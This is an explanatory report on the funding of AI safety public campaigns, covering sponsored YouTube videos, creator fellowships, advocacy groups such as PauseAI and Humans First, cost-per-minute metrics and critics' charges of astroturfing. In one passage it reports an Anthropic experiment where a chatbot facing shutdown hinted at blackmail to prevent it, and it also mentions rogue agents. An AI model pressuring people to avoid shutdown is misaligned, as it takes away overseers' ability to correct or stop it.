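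More recent funding goes to people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report reprinted in April 2026, is the fullest press account of this change. Sponsored videos can draw far more views than an advocacy group's own channel. The clearest example is ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The report does not give the price of either deal.

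Sponsored creators do not necessarily share their sponsors' views. Hank Green, whose channel ran the SciShow episode, told the *Post* that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he took the view seriously. He also pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of the AI companies' hype.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays creators through its Digital Media Accelerator, which had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is modest for an organisation that received about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin. FLI seeks creators who already have a following and would ideally cover AI safety regularly. It suggests explainer series, daily AI news on TikTok, newsletters and podcasts. Recipients must disclose FLI's support in a way that suits their platform.

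FLI tells applicants to the accelerator that AI companies are "recklessly racing" to build systems they cannot control. Since September 2026 it has given priority to content about the race to replace humans, harmful incidents and losing control of AI. FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is a $250,000 grant to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. FLI also ran a contest for videos, games and writing that engaged with *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by its director, Anthony Aguirre (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries partly on how well they reflected an understanding of the essay's key ideas. Of all these schemes, the contest came closest to rewarding people for passing on a particular message.

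The Frame Fellowship trains creators. Its first round lasted eight weeks and took about a dozen people, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society. This condition on subject matter is broad, since a video about automation at work counts as much as one about extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks about AI mainly in terms of jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

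Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* introduces the 14 people whom Frame chose from hundreds of applicants for its second round, a ten-week programme in San Francisco starting on 7 September 2026. They include a former CNBC correspondent, a former BBC and CNN video journalist and an investigative reporter who has worked for the *New York Times*. Several were to work during the programme with organisations in the field, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to account. This would tie them to the field more closely than a rule about subject matter. Neither Frame's announcement nor the *Post* report names Frame's donors, which is awkward for a programme that trains people to inform the public.

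Other videos come from channels devoted to AI, such as Drew Spartz's Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. One of his videos described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot, facing shutdown, hinted that it might blackmail someone to prevent it. The video did badly until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. This example complicates the criticism that donors are to blame for alarming videos, because YouTube's audience rewarded the more frightening title.

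80,000 Hours launched its own video channel, AI in Context, in July 2025. The channel's first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans and may wipe them out. The second was about Grok, Elon Musk's xAI chatbot, which had called itself "MechaHitler". In a retrospective, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that the first video had 8.9 million views, when it had expected between 15,000 and 50,000, and that the second had 2.7 million. Each cost between $160,000 and $175,000, including staff time. Some viewers complained of fearmongering, though 97% of the ratings on the *AI 2027* video were likes.

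### How funders judge value for money

Effective altruists usually want to know what a dollar buys, and video at least supplies numbers. Austin Chen runs Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, and Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants there. They proposed to measure channels by "quality-adjusted" minutes of viewing per dollar:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

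The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The last three are weights that someone has to choose:

- **Qa, the audience.** An average person counts as 1, and someone with more influence or talent counts for more. Chen and Abramovitch expect most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggest a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president.
- **Qf, fidelity.** This combines how important the message is with how well the video conveys it. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1.
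- **Qm, alignment of the message.** It runs from 1, for exactly what the donor wants viewers to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

Miles's own channel shows how much depends on the weights. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes, on the assumption that viewers see about a third of each video. They put its cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. They gave his audience a weight of 12, partly because a few people told them they had careers in AI safety at least partly thanks to his videos. His fidelity weight is 1 by definition. The result is

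31.6 × 12 × 1 × Qm ≈ 379 × Qm

quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A donor who fully shares Miles's message sets Qm at 1 and gets 379. One who would half as soon fund it gets about 190. Someone who thinks the videos spread needless fear would choose a negative number, and then every extra viewer makes the result worse. The method can help people who already agree about the message to compare channels, but it can't show a critic that the money was well spent.

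Chen and Abramovitch concluded that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that a dollar would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes through YouTube adverts or a Super Bowl advert, and 10 by paying people the average world wage to watch. Before adjustment, Miles's videos therefore get about four times as much viewing time per dollar as adverts. The much larger advantage after adjustment comes from the audience weight. They also noted that their figures are averages, whereas a donor needs to know what the next dollar would buy, which may be much less for a channel that has already reached most of its likely audience.

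The underlying data were also unreliable. One creator replied that the analysis had overstated his costs threefold and understated his viewing time about tenfold. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389, which would put him above even the highest possible score for Miles. He also pointed out that the analysis had credited FLI's podcast with all 17 million views on FLI's channel, when the podcast had about one million, and that some podcasts pay for adverts that inflate their view counts. Abramovitch had presented the work as a first attempt and did not think it should cause large shifts in funding. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, was less cautious about such numbers, advertising a three-month fellowship for twenty creators as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar.

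80,000 Hours used a simpler measure, the cost of an hour's viewing, which it put at $0.11 for the *AI 2027* video and $0.39 for the one about Grok. But it is hard to decide what an hour of viewing is worth. If BlueDot's 10,000 alumni each studied for 40 hours, they studied for 400,000 hours in total, while people watched the *AI 2027* video for 1.4 million hours. Few funders would conclude that the video had achieved more than three times as much as all of BlueDot's teaching.

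80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video and between about $1.20 and $117 for the second. The charity considered even the high end reasonable by the standards of its other programmes. The range was so wide mostly because the charity knew little about the audience. It acknowledged that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour. When a reader asked what the programme was meant to achieve, 80,000 Hours replied that the team had not yet settled on a final measure.

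In a review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported spending $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorship of YouTubers. The campaigns reached hundreds of millions of people and generally met expectations. But when the charity examined whether they were attracting the people most likely to take up the careers it recommends, it found that attracting them cost more than it wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year and shifted towards making its own videos. It has not yet found an equivalent test for those videos.

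## Funding for advocacy groups and grassroots campaigns

Groups that ask the public or lawmakers to act receive much less from the large donors than researchers do. In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, reviewed the grants that AI safety funders had published and found that less than 2% of the money had gone to direct advocacy, meaning mostly lobbying. Funders don't publish every grant, so the former employee thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%, and someone who knew the field's finances guessed 2.5%. That 2.5% would be about $14 million of the $554 million that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for 2025. Public campaigning as a whole gets more, because it also includes videos, outreach grants and advertising.

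Tax law is one obstacle to funding advocacy groups. In the US, a gift to an advocacy nonprofit isn't tax-deductible, and donor-advised funds and foundations often can't make such gifts. A charity that gives these groups too much can lose its tax-exempt status. Funders have also disagreed about whether campaigning does any good.

### Who pays for which group

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco in 2022. It does technical research and public campaigning. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Coefficient Giving gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. CAIS's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

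CAIS also wants a larger public audience. In June 2026 it advertised a social media job paying $120,000 to $160,000 a year. According to *谁在给我们制造AI焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, the advert called public awareness the largest single bottleneck in AI safety. The new employee was to "build the amplifier network" of creators who would pass on the centre's material.

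The table shows what is on record for some of the other groups.

| Group | What it wants | Money on record |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | Security for AI chips and other national security measures | Grants from SFF |
| Encode | State and federal AI laws | A fairly large grant from FLI and a smaller one from SFF |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks | A grant from Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation |
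| CAIP (closed in 2025) | Strong federal regulation of the most advanced AI | Grants from SFF |
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause advanced AI | Under $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI US | A treaty against building AGI until it is safe | Small gifts and grants; a planned budget of just under $300,000 a year |

Nonprofits seldom have to name their donors, which limits what anyone can find out about the funding of ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. ControlAI briefs lawmakers and sponsors videos.

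Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance, a charity that began work in 2025. He was an early organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. The Alliance opened with a six-figure advertising campaign that had different messages for left and right. It opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. In November 2026 it joined other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to freeze new AI models.

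### An advocacy group that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked Congress to license the most advanced AI systems, require independent auditors to evaluate them, make liability stricter for developers, and give the government emergency powers. Critics of effective altruism say the whole network wants something close to this. In two years, CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and got safety changes into three draft bills. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was the only large grantmaker to back CAIP, and did so more than once. CAIP closed in 2025 because it could not pay its costs.

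CAIP was partly at fault. It hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding team members after disagreements about direction. People familiar with the funders told the former employee that these mistakes mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy. The former employee partly accepted this but argued that funders held lobbying to a much higher standard than research. Funders had a reason to do so, because failed lobbying can tie a cause to one party or leave a bad law in place for decades, while a failed research project usually wastes only money. Some also worried that a weak group would use up the little time congressional staffers have for AI, which CAIP's director estimated at 20 to 30 minutes a year.

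CAIP's closure is some evidence against the claim that AI safety campaigns are funded by a single coordinated source. The group lobbied for strict regulation and ran out of money in a year when the field spent about half a billion dollars. Coordinated funders might also have dropped a group that performed badly, so the closure doesn't rule out coordination. But SFF funded CAIP while the others declined, which looks more like separate decisions. Similar training among the funders' staff may still have influenced those decisions. By the former employee's count, the major funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and people with similar training can reject the same application without consulting each other.

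Some effective altruists suspected a financial motive. One wrote that Moskovitz and Karnofsky stood to gain if certain AI companies did well, and that Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. This person thought both men were sincere but wondered whether such ties made funders reluctant to fund pressure on the industry. The former employee thought it more likely that some funders trusted the companies to behave responsibly. Neither offered direct evidence. Conservative critics, by contrast, complain that the same donors are too willing to fund attacks on AI companies.

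### The argument over PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a group on the chat platform Discord. It is now a federation with national groups in more than fifteen countries. Its legal entity is a Dutch foundation with charity status, which PauseAI says dates from February 2024. Its website links to a page showing who donated and how much.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation under different leaders. Its founder, Holly Elmore, wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that she could leave her previous job because donors from Giving What We Can, who did not need a tax deduction, sent her about $400 to $10,000 each. She also received a grant from Lightspeed as an individual. She asked for small gifts because many common sources of charitable money exclude political organisations like hers.

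PauseAI appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, when it expected to run out of money in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Its leaders argued, as MIRI did, that politicians need pressure from voters before they act. They cited Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support.

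The appeal answered four objections:

- **Public opinion has little influence on a decision like this.** PauseAI replied that organised voters change what politicians can afford to do, even when the politicians are already convinced.
- **Nobody can build a large enough movement in time.** PauseAI pointed to what it had done on very little money.
- **A mass movement would drift, polarise or turn against all AI.** PauseAI has a charter, a code of conduct and a brand licence that its head office can withdraw from a chapter.
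- **A pause is impossible.** PauseAI answered that this belief is one reason nobody tries, and that its supporters would help to pass other safety laws too.

PauseAI's results are respectable for its funding. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest to date. Around 200 people apply to volunteer each month, and the French chapter has more than a hundred paying members. PauseAI's chief executive estimated at least an 80% chance that the group would build a large and effective movement within two years if it had ten times the resources, but a march of 300 people after three years of organising is weak evidence for that estimate.

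Some readers were more concerned about PauseAI's candour than its strategy. One argued that nobody could evaluate PauseAI without knowing its history with PauseAI US, which the appeal had covered in a brief note. PauseAI's staff promised to give a fuller account later. Another reader asked whether the volunteers who run local chapters knew that the central organisation might close in October.

PauseAI UK said that a large part of the funding available to it came from people who would give only if their names were not made public. It explained that some legitimate donors work for AI companies and fear retaliation. The chapter therefore asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 where the money came from and whether they have major financial interests in AI, and its board decides whether to accept the donation. Its director admitted that secret donors are embarrassing for a movement that wants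 to show its views are mainstream. The policy protects the chapter from a manipulative donor only if the board is careful. Outsiders have to trust that it is, since all four board members are long-standing PauseAI supporters.

PauseAI says its protests are peaceful, and it refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. StopAI, a smaller group in San Francisco, uses civil disobedience and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

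### A test for astroturfing

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign that people at the top organised and paid for as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. A rich donor does not make a campaign astroturf, because plenty of genuine movements have had rich donors. Five questions help to tell the difference:

- Who started the group?
- Who pays for it?
- Who decides what it does?
- Are its members or speakers real people who believe what they say?
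- Does the group tell its audience all this?

Honesty with the audience about who funds and directs a group matters most. A group with professional founders and a single donor deceives nobody if it is open about them, but a campaign can mislead people about who is directing it even if it has thousands of sincere supporters.

### "Protect What's Human"

FLI launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The headline of *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) presented this maximum as the actual amount, calling the campaign an "$8m advertising blitz". The North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that $1.2 million was going to television,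 streaming and online adverts in that state. That is at least twice what PauseAI had spent worldwide in three years.

The two adverts show farmers, carpenters, children and parents. Their message is that people have always had tools, but the tools never replaced them. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that AI systems need outside tests before release, as new drugs do. He also spoke of risks "to the human race as a whole", which the adverts address only in terms of work and family.

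That choice has a practical reason. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. PauseAI has made the same calculation, with a campaign that uses fear of job losses to start conversations about catastrophe. Campaigners of every kind begin with what their audience cares about. But a viewer whom these adverts persuade to support AI regulation may still think extinction far-fetched.

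Most of the criticism concerns the people FLI recruited to speak. FLI used an agency called People First, and Huxiu describes a recruitment page that sought construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. The agency paid them for each post, however few followers they had. Huxiu calls the result public opinion bought for $8 million.

The agency's marketing gives this charge some support. People First offers clients "Real people, ready to champion your cause", arguing that people trust each other more than traditional adverts. In its guide for creators, it explains that some campaigns are open only to people of a certain age, region, gender, race or ethnicity. A client who hires people this way is paying partly for the impression that a typical teacher or parent holds a certain view.

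Huxiu overstates the cost in its summary, which says FLI put $8 million into recruiting ordinary people. That was the limit for the whole campaign, including the television adverts. At the launch, FLI defended the campaign as a way to "spotlight" the stories of everyday Americans, who it said were missing from an election debate in which political committees opposed to regulation were spending heavily.

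Megan Garcia, the best-known speaker in FLI's campaign, sued an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She sued before the campaign existed, so FLI did not pay her to take up her view. Huxiu accepts that her grief is genuine but objects that an expensive lobbying campaign gives her testimony extra political weight. Any campaign that quotes a victim has this effect.

The adverts are not astroturf, because FLI started, funds and directs the campaign and announced it under its own name, and few viewers mistake a television advert for a spontaneous movement. The creators' videos are harder to classify. The speakers are real people, but an agency chose them partly for who they appear to be. Their videos are astroturf if the speakers don't believe what they say, or if viewers can't tell that someone paid for the videos. FLI's Digital Media Accelerator has a disclosure rule,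 and enforcing it on People First's recruits would address the second concern.

### Humans First

Joe Allen, a former correspondent for former Trump adviser Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, was using the phrase "Humans First" by May 2025. He met Hendrycks and Zhang of CAIS that year, and he says they began discussing a new organisation in the summer. Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a CAIS associate, incorporated it in California in January 2026.

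Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its left wing. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, led its right wing. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended her.

NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that CAIS had incubated Humans First and given it a loan, which the group would repay from donations. Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their backers. Spitfire News reported that Anthropic was one of the 11 companies on the group's list. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, so if his donations to CAIS helped fund the loan, they also helped fund a campaign against a company in which he had a stake.

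Jordan Schachtel's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had built to win over conservatives who would never listen to them directly. Schachtel wrote that Zhang and Agarwal had not publicised their jobs at CAIS, that the group's website did not name them, and that its early Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism. David Sacks shared the article in a post that received over 21 million views. Schachtel has a side in this dispute, since Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group.

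Allen replied that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged" and had worked on the subject for years. CAIS also rejected the accusation, writing that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. Kremer told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. These replies address motives and beliefs but don't establish how much CAIS paid or what it got in return.

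In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and began to turn its left wing into a separate organisation. Transformer found that the accusations about effective altruism seemed to have played a significant part in the split, though Kremer and others called it practical. Allen left because he wanted a nonpartisan movement. In May, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the group organised a letter in which more than 60 allies of President Trump asked him to have AI models vetted before release.

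The change did not satisfy its opponents. In July the conservative site Townhall repeated the charge of a hidden network in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026). A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

Schachtel is right about how Humans First began. Two people from CAIS incorporated it, CAIS lent it money, and The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes it as a CAIS spin-off. It was therefore not a spontaneous movement, although Allen had the name and much of the idea before CAIS was involved.

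Schachtel's claim that effective altruists still control Humans First is weaker. Kremer has hired staff from Trump's campaigns and turned the group's attention to data centres, which suggests that she makes her own decisions. However, a lender who has not been repaid can still have influence, and the terms of the loan are not public. Schachtel also does not identify any Humans First proposal that would restrict speech. The group's pledge concerned political donations, and in its letter the group asked for tests of AI models.

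Between 50 and 75 people came to Humans First's Manhattan town hall, and in July more than 30 protested in Kenilworth, New Jersey, despite wildfire smoke and heavy rain. None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, was there to stop a local data centre. The turnout shows that anger about AI is genuine, but these people are hardly members of Humans First, and its leaders can't claim to speak for them on AI safety in general.

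Humans First has been only partly open about its money. An organiser told Spitfire News, when asked, that CAIS funded the group, and another told NBC about the loan. According to Schachtel, the group's website did not say who founded Humans First. By the summer the group had not repaid the loan. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders. Humans First could answer much of the criticism by publishing the loan agreement and a list of its donors.

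## The case that the money manufactured public fear

Some critics argue that a few rich donors paid for the public's fear of AI catastrophe. These critics include officials in the Trump administration, conservative media and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose maps of the movement many of the others cite. In the strongest version of the argument, a few donors with the same belief have enough money to support most of the people whom a lawmaker or journalist might ask for a second opinion. Some critics describe a plot, but this version could be true even if nobody lied or took orders.

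### How the argument runs

1. A few donors believe that advanced AI could end humanity and that preventing this deserves a great deal of money.
2. They pay for research, training, journalism and advocacy at the same time, so people who share the belief turn up in every part of the debate.
3. The recipients cite, hire and interview one another.
4. The public and lawmakers hear the same warning from a scientist, a reporter and a congressional aide, and mistake repetition for independent agreement.
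5. Voters' fear and the apparent consensus among experts lead to the strict regulation that the donors wanted.

An imaginary Senate aide in 2026 reads an article by a reporter whose salary the Tarbell Center pays. The article is about an incident that Redwood Research investigated, involving rogue OpenAI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. She asks a colleague about it, a fellow on a donor-funded placement. At home, her son is watching Rational Animations. These four sources of concern seem separate, but Coefficient Giving has supported all of them. The incident and the investigation are real, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood's dependence on Coefficient's money.

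Sources not hostile to the movement support parts of this account. The donors' early focus on elite institutions created what The Philadelphia Inquirer calls a "pipeline of talent" into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says work on AI safety has traditionally excluded the public by design. Transformer depends mainly on Coefficient's money, so it has little reason to exaggerate the point.

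In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt also writes that for some campaigners AI panic is their product, career and source of income. A group founded to prevent a catastrophe will rarely announce that the catastrophe is unlikely, because it would then have to find another purpose or close. Many single-issue charities have the same incentive, but groups warning of a future AI catastrophe have no equivalent of the cases that a malaria charity can count.

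The critics have less evidence that recipients mainly cite one another. They give examples, but a proper test would count how often funded groups cite each other and how often they cite people outside the network.

### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

The argument reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Chuck Schumer was then leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation. His three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a senator involved in plans to license AI, had a funded fellow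 who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the congressional committees developing AI rules.

The fellowships were legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. The Horizon Institute, which runs the fellowship, replied that it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their ideology.

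Horizon's reply does not fully answer Stretton. A fellowship in AI policy may attract mostly people who already worry about AI, so the fellows would lean one way even without screening. However, a senator drafting an AI bill is more likely than most senators to want an AI specialist. The placements are good evidence that the donors had access to the people writing the rules. To show influence, critics would need to identify a bill or a vote that changed because of a fellow's advice.

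Other reporters found a similar pattern outside Congress. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded groups that had appeared within a few months, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on the development of advanced models. VentureBeat interviewed people in AI policy who were deeply concerned about the movement's billionaire funding and growing reach, though some of them accepted that longer-term risks belong in the policy debate.

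Politico's sources in 2023 feared that a focus on distant dangers would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would restrain technology companies. Conservative critics now say the same network is producing too much regulation. A network could delay one kind of rule while promoting another, but critics who cite the 2023 reporting as proof of an anti-industry campaign leave out the sources' concern.

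### Weiss-Blatt's "top-down" movement

Weiss-Blatt generalized from such findings. In her Techdirt article *2023*, she described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that carried calls for a moratorium on AI from the mass media to politicians' talking points. In her Techdirt article *2024*, she called the result a top-down movement that depended heavily on a few effective altruist billionaires, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried.

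Weiss-Blatt's evidence includes people who made frightening predictions and then gained access to lawmakers. Max Tegmark of FLI said there would be no humans on the planet in the not-too-distant future, and later spoke at a US Senate forum on AI. Connor Leahy, of the company Conjecture, said he did not expect humanity to survive the century, and later proposed a global "kill switch" for AI to Britain's House of Lords. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS put the probability of doom at 80% and worked with the California senator Scott Wiener on SB 1047, the AI safety bill. She concludes that campaigners scare people and use the fear to support strict rules, and that those who listened end up regretting it.

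She also objects to the legal thresholds the campaigners proposed. Several proposals used the number of calculations needed to train a model as a rough measure of its power. CAIS proposed a ban on open-source models (those that anyone can download and modify) above 10²³ calculations, which would have outlawed Meta's Llama 2. FLI wanted stringent regulation above 10²⁵, a hundred times higher, and said this would cover fewer than ten existing systems. AI companies have since trained many models beyond both limits, and Weiss-Blatt thinks the proposals now look ridiculous.

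This is a fair criticism of the CAIS proposal, and it should lower confidence in the judgement of people who wanted to ban models as weak as Llama 2. FLI's proposal is harder to dismiss, because a rule can require checks on a powerful system without assuming it will cause a disaster. Even if a limit proves too low, systems well above it may still be dangerous.

The final step, in which fear produces regulation, has a mixed record even in Weiss-Blatt's account. She credits Tegmark with helping to persuade the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act. But a coalition of academics and startup founders formed against California's SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. Weiss-Blatt presents 2024 as the year the panic backfired. California did pass a milder law in 2025.

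Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, also doubted that public alarm produces policy. He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and his examples included export controls on chips and a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act. He called public argument a small, though perhaps necessary, part of the work needed. His account counts against the idea that the donors' main method was to frighten the public. The behind-the-scenes work he described is also a better example than any YouTube video for critics who worry about quiet influence on officials.

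### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, the Trump adviser David Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research to make a much stronger claim. Roytburg reports that Sacks said a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which far more people in China than in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. At Davos in January 2026, he called the pessimism a "self-inflicted injury", according to Fortune (2026).

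Weiss-Blatt's maps show who funds whom. Sacks's argument also requires evidence that the funding changed what ordinary Americans think. A large, centralised and expensive network can still fail to persuade many people.

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that technology and scientific progress have "drastically improved human well-being", and that this is why much of its work focuses on them. The organisation said AI had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It described the work it supports as thoughtful, nonpartisan and aimed at managing the risks and realising the benefits.

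The statement is a good answer to the accusation that the funder is hostile to technology, but it does little to address the charge of manufactured agreement. Open Philanthropy cited agreement among leaders as a sign that the risks are real, but Sacks's complaint is that donors helped create such agreement. A stronger reply would have named people who reached the same view without Open Philanthropy's money.

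Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Roytburg more directly, calling the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest. Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of separate entities, including university laboratories and blogs, which may use similar language without coordinating. Adelstein also said that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If he is right, the public's main fears are not the one the donors funded. Sacks could reply that a campaign about extinction makes people more suspicious of AI in general, but he would need evidence of that too.

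The accusation has since become a standard argument against AI regulation. Nathan Leamer directs Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to a super PAC that the AI industry supports. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* interview in which he said a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" was disregarding the consequences, mainly that America would fall behind in the AI race. His argument is about the harm the fear would do, and it would matter even if nobody had paid to spread that fear.

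### The attacks of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, published a post about his resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed, as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the probability of human extinction. Some estimates were 10% or 20%, and others were far higher. Coxon warned on Fox News that self-improving AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, was suspicious of how an unknown researcher calling for regulation had become prominent "out of nowhere".

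Senior officials then attacked effective altruism by name. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes a 16 September post from an X account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon. The post showed Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Nolan and Forlini quote another of the department's posts, "Americanism, not effective altruism". They report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian", and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Hegseth's complaint seems to come from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which has little to do with donors' public campaigns.

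The officials gave the case political force but added hardly any evidence. Nolan and Forlini see the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. That is a judgement about motive, but the timing is consistent with it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had issued their own warnings that month, and Trump had quickly rejected an international slowdown.

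This wave of alarm began with an employee of an AI company, which counts against the claim that donors manufacture the fear. Critics can answer that donors spent years helping people who share their worries get jobs at such companies. That is a reasonable suspicion about the industry as a whole, but applying it to Coxon would require evidence that a donor paid for his training, arranged his publicity or influenced his views.

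### A route to regulatory capture

Some critics think the aim is power over the industry, or profit from it. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it should restrain. In this version of the charge, frightened lawmakers pass rules that large AI companies can afford to follow and startups can't, and donors who own shares in the large companies gain from the rules their grantees demanded.

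*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, makes a broader version of this argument. It describes a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission safety evaluations, safety groups produce and interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropists then subsidise journalists who cover the risks. The resulting fear, it argues, strengthens demands to give evaluators more power, so the people who defined the danger end up officially judging it. It also says that investors in AI companies support the groups that assess those companies.

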